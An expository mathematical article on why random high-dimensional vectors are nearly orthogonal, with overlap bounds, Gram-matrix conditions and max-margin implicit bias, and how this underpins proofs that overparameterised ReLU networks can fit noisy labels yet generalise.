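# Near-orthogonality of random high-dimensional data and its use in generalisation proofs for overparameterised models

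## What problem do nearly orthogonal data help to solve?

Independent random vectors in a space of many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular to each other, a property called near-orthogonality. Seen from the centre of a sphere in ten thousand dimensions, two random points on its surface are almost always within about two degrees of perpendicular, whereas on an ordinary globe they can be at almost any angle. Researchers in learning theory, which studies when a model trained on examples will predict well on new ones, use this fact to prove how a model can memorise every training label, including wrong ones, and still predict nearly all new examples correctly.

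### Inputs, angles and networks

A training set holds $n$ examples, each consisting of an input $x_i$, which is a vector of $d$ numbers, and a label $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The inner product of two inputs is $x\cdot x'=\sum_k x_k x'_k$, and the length of an input is $\|x\|=\sqrt{x\cdot x}$. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, which we call their overlap. The overlap is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) vectors and $-1$ for opposite ones. A dataset is nearly orthogonal when every overlap between distinct inputs is close to 0, and how close depends on the theorem. The standard way to get such data is to sample inputs uniformly from the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1, so that no direction is more likely than another. On the unit sphere, the overlap equals the inner product.

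The model in most of what follows is a two-layer ReLU network with biases,

$$N_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max\{0,z\}.$$

Each of the $m$ neurons computes $w_j\cdot x+b_j$, replaces a negative result with zero (this is the ReLU function $\sigma$) and multiplies by an output weight $v_j$. The bias $b_j$ does not depend on the input. The sign of $N_\theta(x)$ is the predicted label. The vector $\theta$ contains all $(d+2)m$ adjustable numbers, or parameters, which is about a million when $d=1000$ and $m=1000$.

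A model is overparameterised when it has enough free parameters to fit any labels on the training set. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a two-layer ReLU network with only $2n+d$ weights that can fit any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. A model interpolates when it fits every training label, so that $y_iN_\theta(x_i)>0$ for all $i$. Label noise flips each correct label independently with probability $p<\tfrac12$, and an interpolating model fits the flipped labels too.

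### Why counting parameters does not explain it

A neural network flexible enough to memorise noise can still predict well, contrary to textbook intuition. Zhang and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network with about 1.65 million parameters, without data augmentation or weight decay (two common safeguards against overfitting), and it correctly classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images. When trained on random labels, the same network again reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance level. When they corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every one, and test error rose steadily with that fraction, reaching chance level only when all the labels were random.

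Classical theory bounds the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the model class. The usual measure of capacity is the VC-dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling, and the bound for $n$ training examples is of order $\sqrt{\text{VC-dimension}/n}$. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC-dimension of ReLU networks with $W$ weights and $L$ layers can grow at least in proportion to $WL\log(W/L)$. When the weights far outnumber the training examples, this bound exceeds 1 and does not restrict the gap.

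Better constants would not help. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that every model disagrees with fresh noisy labels at least a fraction $p$ of the time, while an interpolating model has zero training error, so the gap between test and training error is at least $p$ however large $n$ becomes. The paper concludes that any such bound is vacuous. This is slightly too strong, because an interpolating model with a gap of exactly $p$ would predict the true labels of fresh data perfectly. The more serious problem is that a bound based only on the model class must also hold when the labels are coin flips. The gap is then one half, so the bound cannot fall below one half for any other data.

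Some researchers doubt that the puzzle needs new theory at all. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that VC-dimension fails here but argues that older bounds succeed, because they charge a model for its own complexity and ignore how many other models the class contains. In the simplest of these, for error rates, one assigns each model $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

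$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac1{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

Bounds in this family can be informative even for models with billions of parameters, but they are less informative when a model memorises noise. A model that reproduces $n$ noisy labels encodes, given the inputs, which labels the noise flipped. For large $n$, this typically makes $\log\frac{1}{P(h)}$ at least about $nH(p)$, where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. At $p=0.1$ the square root is then at least about 0.40 for every large $n$, while a model that has learned the truth errs on only 10% of noisy test labels. So this inequality can show that an interpolating model beats guessing, but it cannot show that the harm from the noise disappears. A proof of that has to use the geometry of the data and the particular solution that training reaches.

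### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The right measure of generalisation is the clean test error, which is the probability that the model disagrees with the true, noise-free label of a new input. If the clean test error is $e$ and noise flips each label with probability $p$, the error against noisy test labels is $p+(1-2p)e$, so either error determines the other.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studied when a perfect fit to noisy data leaves prediction close to the best possible. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) distinguished this benign case from two others, tempered and catastrophic overfitting. For $\pm1$ labels, an interpolating method's overfitting is benign if its clean test error tends to zero, tempered if the error tends to a value strictly between zero and one half, and catastrophic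 if it tends to one half, which is no better than guessing.

The standard tempered example is the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training input. It interpolates because each training input is its own nearest neighbour. With enough data, the closest training input almost always has the same true label as the new one, but noise has flipped its recorded label with probability $p$. The clean test error therefore tends to $p$. Against noisy test labels, the rule errs when exactly one of the two labels has flipped, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p=0.1$ that is 18%, compared with 10% for the best possible rule. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes the result as reasonable generalisation at roughly twice the unavoidable error. Each flipped label causes errors in the region around its training input, and those regions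 together fill a fraction $p$ of the space. Benign overfitting requires them to shrink to almost nothing.

It matters a great deal in this literature whether the input dimension $d$ stays fixed or grows with the number of data points $n$. Mallinar and colleagues held $d$ fixed and found that standard image networks trained to interpolation are tempered. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, the excess error did not go away as $n$ grew. They saw the same with inputs uniform on the sphere in 10 dimensions and a true label that is always $+1$, where the clean test error rose almost in proportion to $p$. Proofs of benign overfitting mostly let $d$ grow with $n$. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all such work on neural networks needs $d$ to be significantly larger than $n$. The two sets of results are compatible, but a theorem that lets $d$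 grow with $n$ does not guarantee benign overfitting when $d$ is fixed.

### Which interpolating network does training find?

An overparameterised network has infinitely many parameter settings that interpolate the training data, and some of them predict poorly on new inputs. Suppose $d>n$ and the true label is always $+1$. Then some direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input. If we add a neuron that contributes $-C\,\sigma(u\cdot x)$, with $C$ a very large constant, to any interpolating network, the new neuron outputs zero on all the training data, so the network still interpolates. But $u\cdot x$ is positive for half of all new inputs on the sphere, and the output is now negative on nearly all of those. The clean test error is close to one half or worse. Low test error therefore cannot be proved for all interpolating networks, and a proof has to establish which of them training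 selects.

The usual mathematical model of training is gradient flow, that is, gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta),\qquad \mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_iN_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

The loss is either exponential, $\ell(z)=e^{-z}$, or logistic, $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. Neither ever reaches zero, so once the network classifies everything correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, and their norm grows without limit. Their direction, $\theta/\|\theta\|$, can still converge. In this network, the direction alone determines the predicted label, because multiplying every parameter by $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c^2$ and doesn't change its sign. Networks with this kind of scaling rule are called homogeneous. Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that a ReLU network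 is still homogeneous if it has biases in the first hidden layer, but not if it has them in later layers.

The limiting direction is tied to the max-margin problem,

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

which asks for the smallest parameters that give every training point an output of at least 1 with the sign of its label. Because outputs scale with the parameters, this amounts to fixing the norm and making the smallest value of $y_iN_\theta(x_i)$, the margin, as large as possible.

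Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that every limit point of the direction is, after rescaling, a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of this problem. The KKT conditions extend Lagrange multipliers to inequality constraints. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, filled the remaining gap by proving that the direction converges to a single limit. The theorem applies once the total loss drops below a threshold, which is $\log 2$ for the logistic loss. Each example's loss is then also below $\log 2$, so the network classifies every example correctly. Later papers often shorten the condition to "the network classifies all the data correctly", which is slightly weaker than what the original proofs assume.

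Parameters $\theta$ form a KKT point if there are numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ such that

1. $\theta=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i y_i\nabla_\theta N_\theta(x_i)$ (stationarity);
2. $y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge1$ for every $i$ (primal feasibility);
3. $\lambda_i\ge0$ for every $i$ (dual feasibility);
4. $\lambda_i\big(y_iN_\theta(x_i)-1\big)=0$ for every $i$ (complementary slackness).

By stationarity, the trained parameters are a weighted sum of the gradients for each training example. By complementary slackness, only examples whose output is exactly at the margin can have nonzero coefficients. Roughly, training leads to this solution because gradient flow moves $\theta$ along a sum of the vectors $y_i\nabla_\theta N_\theta(x_i)$, and under the exponential loss the coefficient of example $i$ is $e^{-y_iN_\theta(x_i)}$. As the outputs grow, examples with more than the minimum margin lose influence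 exponentially fast, so the parameters come to consist of contributions from the examples at the minimum margin.

For the two-layer network the gradient is easy to compute. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if neuron $j$ is active on $x_i$ and 0 if it is not (at the corner of the ReLU any value in between is allowed). Stationarity then gives

$$w_j=v_j\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i y_i s_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=v_j\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i y_i s_{ij}.$$

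Every neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs. This rules out the harmful neuron above, because its direction $u$ was perpendicular to all of those inputs.

The theorem has gaps that the later proofs must work around. It assumes, but does not prove, that training reaches a low loss. A KKT point also need not solve the max-margin problem. For linear classifiers the two coincide, as *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) points out, but *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that for two-layer ReLU networks a KKT point may not even be a local optimum. Convergence to the limit can also be very slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network of two neurons trained on two points and found that the distance between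 its decision boundary and the best position shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, halving the distance reached after a million steps takes about a trillion steps. Slow convergence need not mean slow learning, though. Vardi cites a result for linear predictors in which the model generalises well long before the margin is close to its maximum.

### The idea behind the proofs

Suppose training adds $\alpha x_i$ to a neuron's weight vector $w$ to correct the output on $x_i$. For inputs on the unit sphere, this changes $w\cdot x$ by $\alpha$ at $x_i$ and by $\alpha\,(x_i\cdot x)$ at any other input $x$. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the second change is tiny, both at the other training points and at a new input. The network can thus fit a wrong label at $x_i$ with little effect elsewhere, while parameters that affect all inputs, such as the biases, produce the label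 that most of the data support. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) make this argument rigorous for inputs uniform on the sphere in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*. However, a training set of $n$ examples can require up to $n$ such corrections, and their tiny effects on other inputs can add up to a large one, so the argument depends on how small the inner products are relative to $n$.

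## Why are random points on a high-dimensional sphere almost orthogonal?

The squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so when $d$ is large most of the coordinates must be small. This alone makes the typical overlap between two random points about $1/\sqrt d$. Knowing the typical overlap is not enough for generalisation proofs, because they involve every pair of training points and a few unusually large overlaps could invalidate the argument. However, overlaps several times the typical size are extremely rare.

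### The typical overlap

Take two independent points $x$ and $x'$, both uniform on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The uniform distribution looks the same after any rotation, so we can rotate the sphere until $x'$ is the north pole, $(1,0,\dots,0)$. The overlap $t=x\cdot x'$ is then just the first coordinate of $x$. Since $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, $t$ has mean 0. And since $x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2=1$ and no coordinate is special, each square has mean $1/d$. So

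$$\mathbb E[t]=0,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(t)=\mathbb E[t^2]=\frac1d .$$

The overlap has a typical (root-mean-square) size of $1/\sqrt d$. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives this as the expected value, but the expected value is zero.

The rotation argument also shows that $t$ has the same distribution wherever $x'$ lies, so $x_1\cdot x_2$ and $x_1\cdot x_3$ are independent even though both involve $x_1$. But the three overlaps $x_1\cdot x_2$, $x_1\cdot x_3$ and $x_2\cdot x_3$ are not jointly independent, because if $x_2$ and $x_3$ both lie very close to $x_1$, they also lie close to each other.

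Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the variance of $t$ shows that $|t|\ge\varepsilon$ with probability at most $1/(d\varepsilon^2)$, which is 1% for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=10{,}000$. This bound is too weak for a whole dataset. A hundred points form 4,950 pairs, so it only limits the expected number of overlaps this large to about 50. The true probability for one pair is about $10^{-23}$, but deriving it requires the full distribution of $t$.

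### Most of the area lies near the equator

Cut the sphere at height $t$ above the equator. The cut is a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$ and dimension one lower, so its area is proportional to $(1-t^2)^{(d-2)/2}$. The band of surface between heights $t$ and $t+dt$ slopes, which makes it wider than $dt$ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-t^2}$. Multiplying the two gives the density of the overlap, which Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, write with its constant as

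$$g(t)=\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt\pi\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2},\qquad -1<t<1,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.

On an ordinary globe, $d=3$ and the exponent is zero. The bands get shorter towards the poles but also slope more, and the two effects cancel exactly, so every overlap from $-1$ to 1 is equally likely. In higher dimensions, the shrinking outweighs the slope. At $d=1{,}000$, the density at $t=0.1$ is less than 1% of its value at the equator. For small $t$, the factor $(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$ is close to $e^{-dt^2/2}$, a bell curve with variance $1/d$, so about 95% of the sphere's area lies within $2/\sqrt d$ of the equator.

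The solid ball behaves the same way. *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) shows that, in any high dimension, a ball of volume 1 has about 96% of its volume in a central slab of width 1. At $d=10{,}000$, this ball is about 48 units across.

Most of the sphere's area lies near the equator, whichever point we choose as the pole. This is possible because a point is near the equator of a given pole whenever its coordinate in that direction is small. For example, a point whose coordinates are all about $1/\sqrt d$ in size is near the equators of all $d$ coordinate axes at once. No point is near every possible equator, though, because each point is as far as it can be from the equator whose pole is that point.

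### A bound on large overlaps

The standard bound on the overlap is

$$\Pr(|t|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Ball proves it for $\varepsilon\le1/\sqrt2$ by comparing volumes. Let $u$ be the pole. The points with $t\ge\varepsilon$ form a cap around $u$. Join every point of the cap to the centre of the sphere to get a solid cone with a rounded end. The cone takes up the same fraction of the unit ball's volume as the cap does of the sphere's area. The whole cone fits inside a smaller ball, with its centre at $\varepsilon u$ and radius $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. To check this, take a point of the cone at distance $r$ from the origin. Its squared distance from $\varepsilon u$ is at most $r^2-2r\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^2$. This expression is largest at one of the ends, $r=0$ or $r=1$, where it equals $\varepsilon^2$ or $1-\varepsilon^2$, and neither exceeds $1-\varepsilon^2$ when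 $\varepsilon\le1/\sqrt2$. Volume in $d$ dimensions scales as the $d$th power of the radius, so the cap's share of the sphere is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon^2)^{d/2}\le e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

The factor of 2 comes from an identical cap around $-u$. For larger $\varepsilon$, a ball of radius $1/(2\varepsilon)$ centred at $u/(2\varepsilon)$ contains the cone, and the same bound follows.

*compsci 514* (Musco, 2019) sketches another proof, using normal random variables. If we draw $d$ independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector $g$ by its length, the result is uniform on the sphere, because the distribution of $g$ has no preferred direction. The overlap with the north pole is then $g_1/\|g\|$, a normal number divided by something very close to $\sqrt d$. The squared length falls below $d/2$ only with exponentially small probability, so the usual normal tail bound on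 $g_1$ gives a bound on the overlap. This bound loses a factor of two in the exponent, but the proof shows why the overlap is approximately normal.

The table compares the bound at $\varepsilon=0.1$ with the exact probability, calculated from the density.

| Dimension $d$ | Typical overlap $1/\sqrt d$ | Typical deviation from 90° | Exact $\Pr(\lvert t\rvert>0.1)$ | Bound $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$ |
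|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 35° | 0.90 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 18° | 0.77 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.7° | 0.32 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.8° | 0.0015 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.57° | $1.2\times10^{-23}$ | $3.9\times10^{-22}$ |

The bound exceeds 1 in the first three rows, where $\varepsilon$ is close to the typical overlap, so it is useless there. For larger $\varepsilon$ it is too high by a factor of ten or thirty, but this hardly matters because the probability falls exponentially.

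Other functions on the sphere also concentrate around a typical value. Suppose $f$ satisfies $|f(x)-f(y)|\le\|x-y\|$ for all points $x$ and $y$ on the sphere, as the overlap with a fixed point does. Then at a random point, $f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its median except with probability at most $Ce^{-cd\varepsilon^2}$, where the constants $C$ and $c$ do not depend on $f$ or $d$. This is called concentration of measure, and the result for the sphere goes back to Paul Lévy. The proof starts from the set where $f$ is at most its median, which covers at least half of the sphere. Among all sets that cover half, a hemisphere gains the least area when we add every point within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The rest of the sphere is then a cap, which has a tiny area when $d$ is large. After rescaling, the result also applies to a ReLU network whose weights do not depend on the input $x$. If small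 changes in the input change the network's output only slightly, the output is nearly the same on almost all of the sphere.

### From one pair to all pairs

A dataset of $n$ points has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. This is the union bound, and here it gives

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{i<j}|x_i\cdot x_j|\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le\frac{n(n-1)}2\cdot2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}\le n^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

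Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every overlap is smaller in size than

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\log n+2\log(1/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. For $n=100$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is 0.053. With a million points it is still only 0.080, because the number of points enters through its logarithm. A new input forms only $n$ pairs with the training set, so the limit for those overlaps is a little lower. In the example with 100 points, it is 0.045.

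Near-orthogonality also makes the distances between points nearly equal, since two points on the unit sphere with overlap $t$ satisfy $\|x-x'\|^2=2-2t$. If no overlap exceeds 0.053 in absolute value, all 4,950 distances lie between 1.37 and 1.46. Near-orthogonality helps a network isolate a wrong label, but Musco notes that it can make nearest-neighbour methods useless, because even an exponentially large sample contains no points close to each other.

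### How large is the largest overlap?

The union bound gives only an upper limit. Cai and colleagues derived the actual distributions of the angles to make precise the folklore that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their results distinguish two versions of this claim, one about most pairs of vectors and one about all pairs.

For most pairs, near-orthogonality needs only a large dimension. Let $\Theta_{ij}$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_j$. As $n$ and $d$ both grow, the collection of rescaled angles $\sqrt{d-2}\,(\pi/2-\Theta_{ij})$ approaches a standard normal distribution, however fast $n$ grows relative to $d$. The approximation works early, too. For a single pair, the curves are already close to normal at $d=5$. For the angle $\Theta$ of one pair, Cai and colleagues also prove, as Proposition 1 in one version of the paper and Proposition 5 in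 the journal, that

$$\Pr\big(|\Theta-\tfrac\pi2|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le K\sqrt d\,(\cos\varepsilon)^{d-2}$$

for some constant $K$. It follows that the angle is within $\sqrt{c\log d/d}$ of a right angle with probability tending to 1, for any $c>1$. They present the inequality as more precise than general concentration results, but Ball's cone argument does slightly better for angles within 45° of perpendicular. It gives $2(\cos\varepsilon)^d$, with no unknown constant and no factor of $\sqrt d$.

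For all pairs at once, the answer depends on how $\log n$ compares with $d$. A rough count explains why. The expected number of pairs with overlap above $t$ is about $\tfrac12n^2(1-t^2)^{d/2}$, ignoring factors that matter less. The largest overlap should be near the value of $t$ at which this count drops to about one, which is

$$t_{\max}\approx\sqrt{1-n^{-4/d}}.$$

The count alone does not prove that such a pair exists, because the overlaps are not jointly independent. Cai and colleagues prove it with the Chen-Stein method, which shows that the number of rare events approximately follows a Poisson distribution when the dependence between them is weak enough. Here the dependence is weak because any two overlaps are independent.

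When $\log n$ is small compared with $d$, the formula simplifies to $t_{\max}\approx\sqrt{4\log n/d}$, and every angle in the dataset tends to 90°. So the union bound gives the right leading term. If $\log n$ grows no faster than $\sqrt d$, Cai and colleagues show more precisely that $d\,t_{\max}^2-4\log n+\log\log n$ converges to a fixed distribution, so $t_{\max}$ varies very little from one random dataset to the next.

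For $n=100$ and $d=10{,}000$, the typical overlap is 0.01 and $\sqrt{4\log n/d}$ is 0.043. The median of the sharper limit law is 0.036, and the most negative overlap is about as large in magnitude as the most positive. So the least orthogonal of the 4,950 pairs is only about four times as far from orthogonal as a typical pair, and its angle is within about 2.5° of 90°.

When $\log n$ is comparable with $d$, the largest overlap no longer tends to zero. If $(\log n)/d$ tends to a constant $\beta$, then $t_{\max}$ tends to $\sqrt{1-e^{-4\beta}}$, which is about 0.20 for $\beta=0.01$ and 0.57 for $\beta=0.1$. Most pairs are still nearly orthogonal, but there are so many pairs that a few point in noticeably similar directions. For 50 points in 30 dimensions, Cai and colleagues put the largest overlap at about 0.615, an angle of 52°, although the typical overlap is only 0.18. They see this as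 a warning for statisticians, because the overlap is also a correlation coefficient. Among 50 unrelated variables with 30 observations each, some pair will look strongly correlated by chance.

When $\log n$ is much larger than $d$, the largest overlap tends to 1, and some points almost coincide. This eventually happens if $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, and the smallest angle shrinks like $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. With $n=10{,}000$ points, the formula for $t_{\max}$ gives 0.19 at $d=1{,}000$, 0.56 at $d=100$ and 0.99 at $d=10$ (the first two are slightly too high at this sample size). In 10 dimensions, where Mallinar and colleagues saw tempered overfitting on the sphere, a large training set therefore contains points with very close neighbours. In 10,000 dimensions, the largest overlap would not reach 0.2 until there were about $e^{100}$ points.

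### How many nearly orthogonal vectors fit?

At most $d$ nonzero vectors in $d$ dimensions can be exactly orthogonal to each other. If negative inner products are also allowed, the maximum rises to $2d$ unit vectors, by a theorem of Rankin that *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) uses. The $d$ coordinate directions and their opposites reach this limit.

Very small overlaps do not allow many more vectors either. For any $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the squares of all $n^2$ inner products, including each vector's product with itself, sum to at least $n^2/d$. The reason is that their Gram matrix, the table of these inner products, has trace $n$ and rank at most $d$. If every overlap is at most $\varepsilon$ in size and $\varepsilon<1/\sqrt d$, this forces

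$$n\le\frac{d}{1-d\varepsilon^2}.$$

At half the typical overlap of random points, $\varepsilon=1/(2\sqrt d)$, there is room for at most $\tfrac43d$ vectors.

If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed while $d$ grows, the number of nearly orthogonal points grows exponentially in $d$. By the union bound, $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}/\sqrt2$ random points on the sphere have pairwise overlaps all below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least one half. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=10{,}000$, that is about 51 billion points, compared with at most 10,000 that are exactly orthogonal. Musco applies the same argument to vectors whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt d$ and also gets an exponential number.

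At moderate dimensions the exponential is still small. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the union bound guarantees more than $d$ vectors only from about $d=3{,}400$. Luisto examines $d=768$, a common size for the vectors that represent words inside language models, and finds that general theorems guarantee few vectors there. One of them is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which maps points into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving their distances. Applied directly, it guarantees only 13 vectors with overlaps up to about one third, far fewer than the 768 coordinate directions. This guarantee is weak because the lemma solves a harder problem. The union bound for random points guarantees more than a billion vectors at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, it guarantees only a handful in 768 dimensions, but Luisto's simulations suggest that between a thousand and a hundred thousand are achievable.

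Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues (2015) showed in *Approximation with Random Bases* that random vectors drawn from a high-dimensional cube typically form exponentially large, nearly orthogonal sets. They also showed that, with probability close to one, even exponentially many of these vectors cannot combine to produce a given unit vector unless some coefficients are very large. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so one of them is an exact combination of the others even if every overlap is tiny. Small overlaps can therefore add up to a large effect. For $n$ vectors, their combined size depends on $n/d$, whereas the largest single overlap depends on $(\log n)/d$.

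## In what sense is each training point fitted by its own direction?

With exactly orthogonal inputs, a linear model can fit each label by adjusting its weights along that point's input, without changing its output on any other training point. With nearly orthogonal inputs, this is only approximately true. Some proofs require the combined effect of the overlaps between inputs to be small only in the typical case, while others require it to be small in the worst case, which takes a much higher dimension.

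### Exactly orthogonal inputs

Take $n$ orthogonal inputs of length 1, labels $y_i=\pm1$ and a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$. In this section the model has to match the labels exactly, $w\cdot x_i=y_i$, because training uses the squared loss. If $n<d$, many vectors $w$ do this, since adding a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs changes no training output. The shortest such $w$ has no perpendicular part, so it is a combination of the training inputs. Taking the inner product of $\sum_i c_ix_i$ with $x_i$ gives $c_i$, so the coefficients must be the labels:

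$$w=\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i,\qquad \|w\|=\sqrt n .$$

Each label appears in exactly one term of $w$. Flipping $y_k$ from $+1$ to $-1$ subtracts $2x_k$ from $w$, which changes the output at $x_k$ from $1$ to $-1$ and leaves every other training output unchanged.

Gradient descent on the squared loss finds this solution if it starts from $w=0$ with a small enough step size, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) note in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Each step adds a combination of training inputs to $w$, so $w$ never gains a part perpendicular to all of them. Descent converges to an interpolator, and only the shortest interpolator has no perpendicular part. This argument holds for any inputs, orthogonal or not.

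### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Let $G$ be the Gram matrix of the training inputs, with entries $G_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$, so that it has ones on the diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. The smallest-norm interpolator is still a combination $w=\sum_i\alpha_ix_i$, and matching the labels now requires $G\alpha=y$. Hence

$$\alpha=G^{-1}y,$$

which is the formula Bartlett and colleagues use in their analysis of linear regression. When the overlaps are small enough,

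$$\alpha_i\approx y_i-\sum_{j\ne i}(x_i\cdot x_j)\,y_j .$$

The coefficient of $x_i$ is its own label minus the output that the other terms already produce there.

The input $x_k$ is therefore no longer exactly the direction that fits $y_k$. The exact direction is

$$u_k=\sum_{i=1}^n (G^{-1})_{ik}\,x_i,$$

which satisfies $u_k\cdot x_k=1$ and $u_k\cdot x_i=0$ for every other training input. Geometrically, $u_k$ is the part of $x_k$ perpendicular to all the other training inputs, rescaled. The interpolator is $w=\sum_k y_ku_k$, and flipping $y_k$ changes it by $2u_k$ in length and direction, up to sign. No other training output moves at all.

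Such directions exist whenever the inputs are linearly independent, even if some of them almost coincide. Near-orthogonality also makes the directions short. If the part of $x_k$ perpendicular to the other inputs has length $h$, then $u_k$ has length $1/h$. For random points on the sphere, $h^2$ averages $1-(n-1)/d$, because the other inputs span $n-1$ of the $d$ dimensions. With $n=100$ and $d=10{,}000$, $u_k$ has length about 1.005 and lies within about 6° of $x_k$. With $n=9{,}900$ and the same $d$, it has length about 10 and lies about 84° from $x_k$. Flipping one label changes the output on a typical new input by about 0.02 when $n=100$ and about 0.2 when $n=9{,}900$.

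### Three conditions on the overlaps

"Nearly orthogonal" can mean three different things in this literature, and they require very different dimensions. The table gives the dimension needed for each when the points are random on the sphere.

| Condition | Dimension needed | Value at $n=100$, $d=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise: every overlap is small | $d$ much larger than $\log n$ | largest overlap about 0.04 |
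| Matrix: $G$ is close to the identity $I$ | $d$ much larger than $n$ | error about 0.21 |
| Worst-case: $n$ times the largest overlap is below 1 | $d$ of order $n^2\log n$ | product about 4, so it fails |

The pairwise condition does not even guarantee that a linear model can interpolate. A million random points in 10,000 dimensions typically satisfy it, but their Gram matrix has rank at most 10,000, so no linear model can match a typical set of labels.

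The matrix condition concerns $\|G-I\|$, the largest factor by which $G-I$ stretches any vector. For random points, the eigenvalues of $G$ lie approximately between $(1-\sqrt{n/d})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{n/d})^2$, which gives

$$\|G-I\|\approx 2\sqrt{\frac nd}+\frac nd .$$

The squared entries of $G-I$ sum to about $n^2/d$, which is also the sum of its $n$ squared eigenvalues, so a typical eigenvalue of $G-I$ has size $\sqrt{n/d}$. The largest is about twice that. Bartlett and colleagues prove a looser version for inputs whose variance differs between directions. All the eigenvalues of $G$ are within a constant factor of each other if the total variance is at least a large constant times $n$ times the largest variance in any direction.

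In the example, the eigenvalues of $G$ run from about 0.81 to 1.21, so the root-mean-square difference between the coefficients $\alpha_i$ and the labels $y_i$ is at most about 0.23, even if an adversary chooses the labels after seeing the inputs. If the labels are independent of the inputs, the difference is about 0.1. These figures are averages over the dataset, and a few coefficients could differ from their labels by more.

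The worst-case condition is that $n$ times the largest overlap between any two inputs is below 1. For every point $x_i$, the absolute overlaps with the other inputs sum to less than this product. So if the condition holds and all coefficients have the same size, the other terms cannot outweigh the point's own term, whatever their signs. Since the largest overlap is about $\sqrt{4\log n/d}$, the condition requires $d>4n^2\log n$, or about 184,000 dimensions for 100 points.

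This test is crude. At $n=100$ and $d=10{,}000$, the absolute overlaps at one point sum to about 0.8, and with random signs they mostly cancel, leaving about 0.1, so the product of 4 overstates the typical interference fortyfold. The test is still convenient in proofs about ReLU networks because a bound on absolute values holds for any signs. In these networks the overlaps influence which inputs activate a neuron and how large the coefficients become, so a proof cannot simply treat the signs as independent and random.

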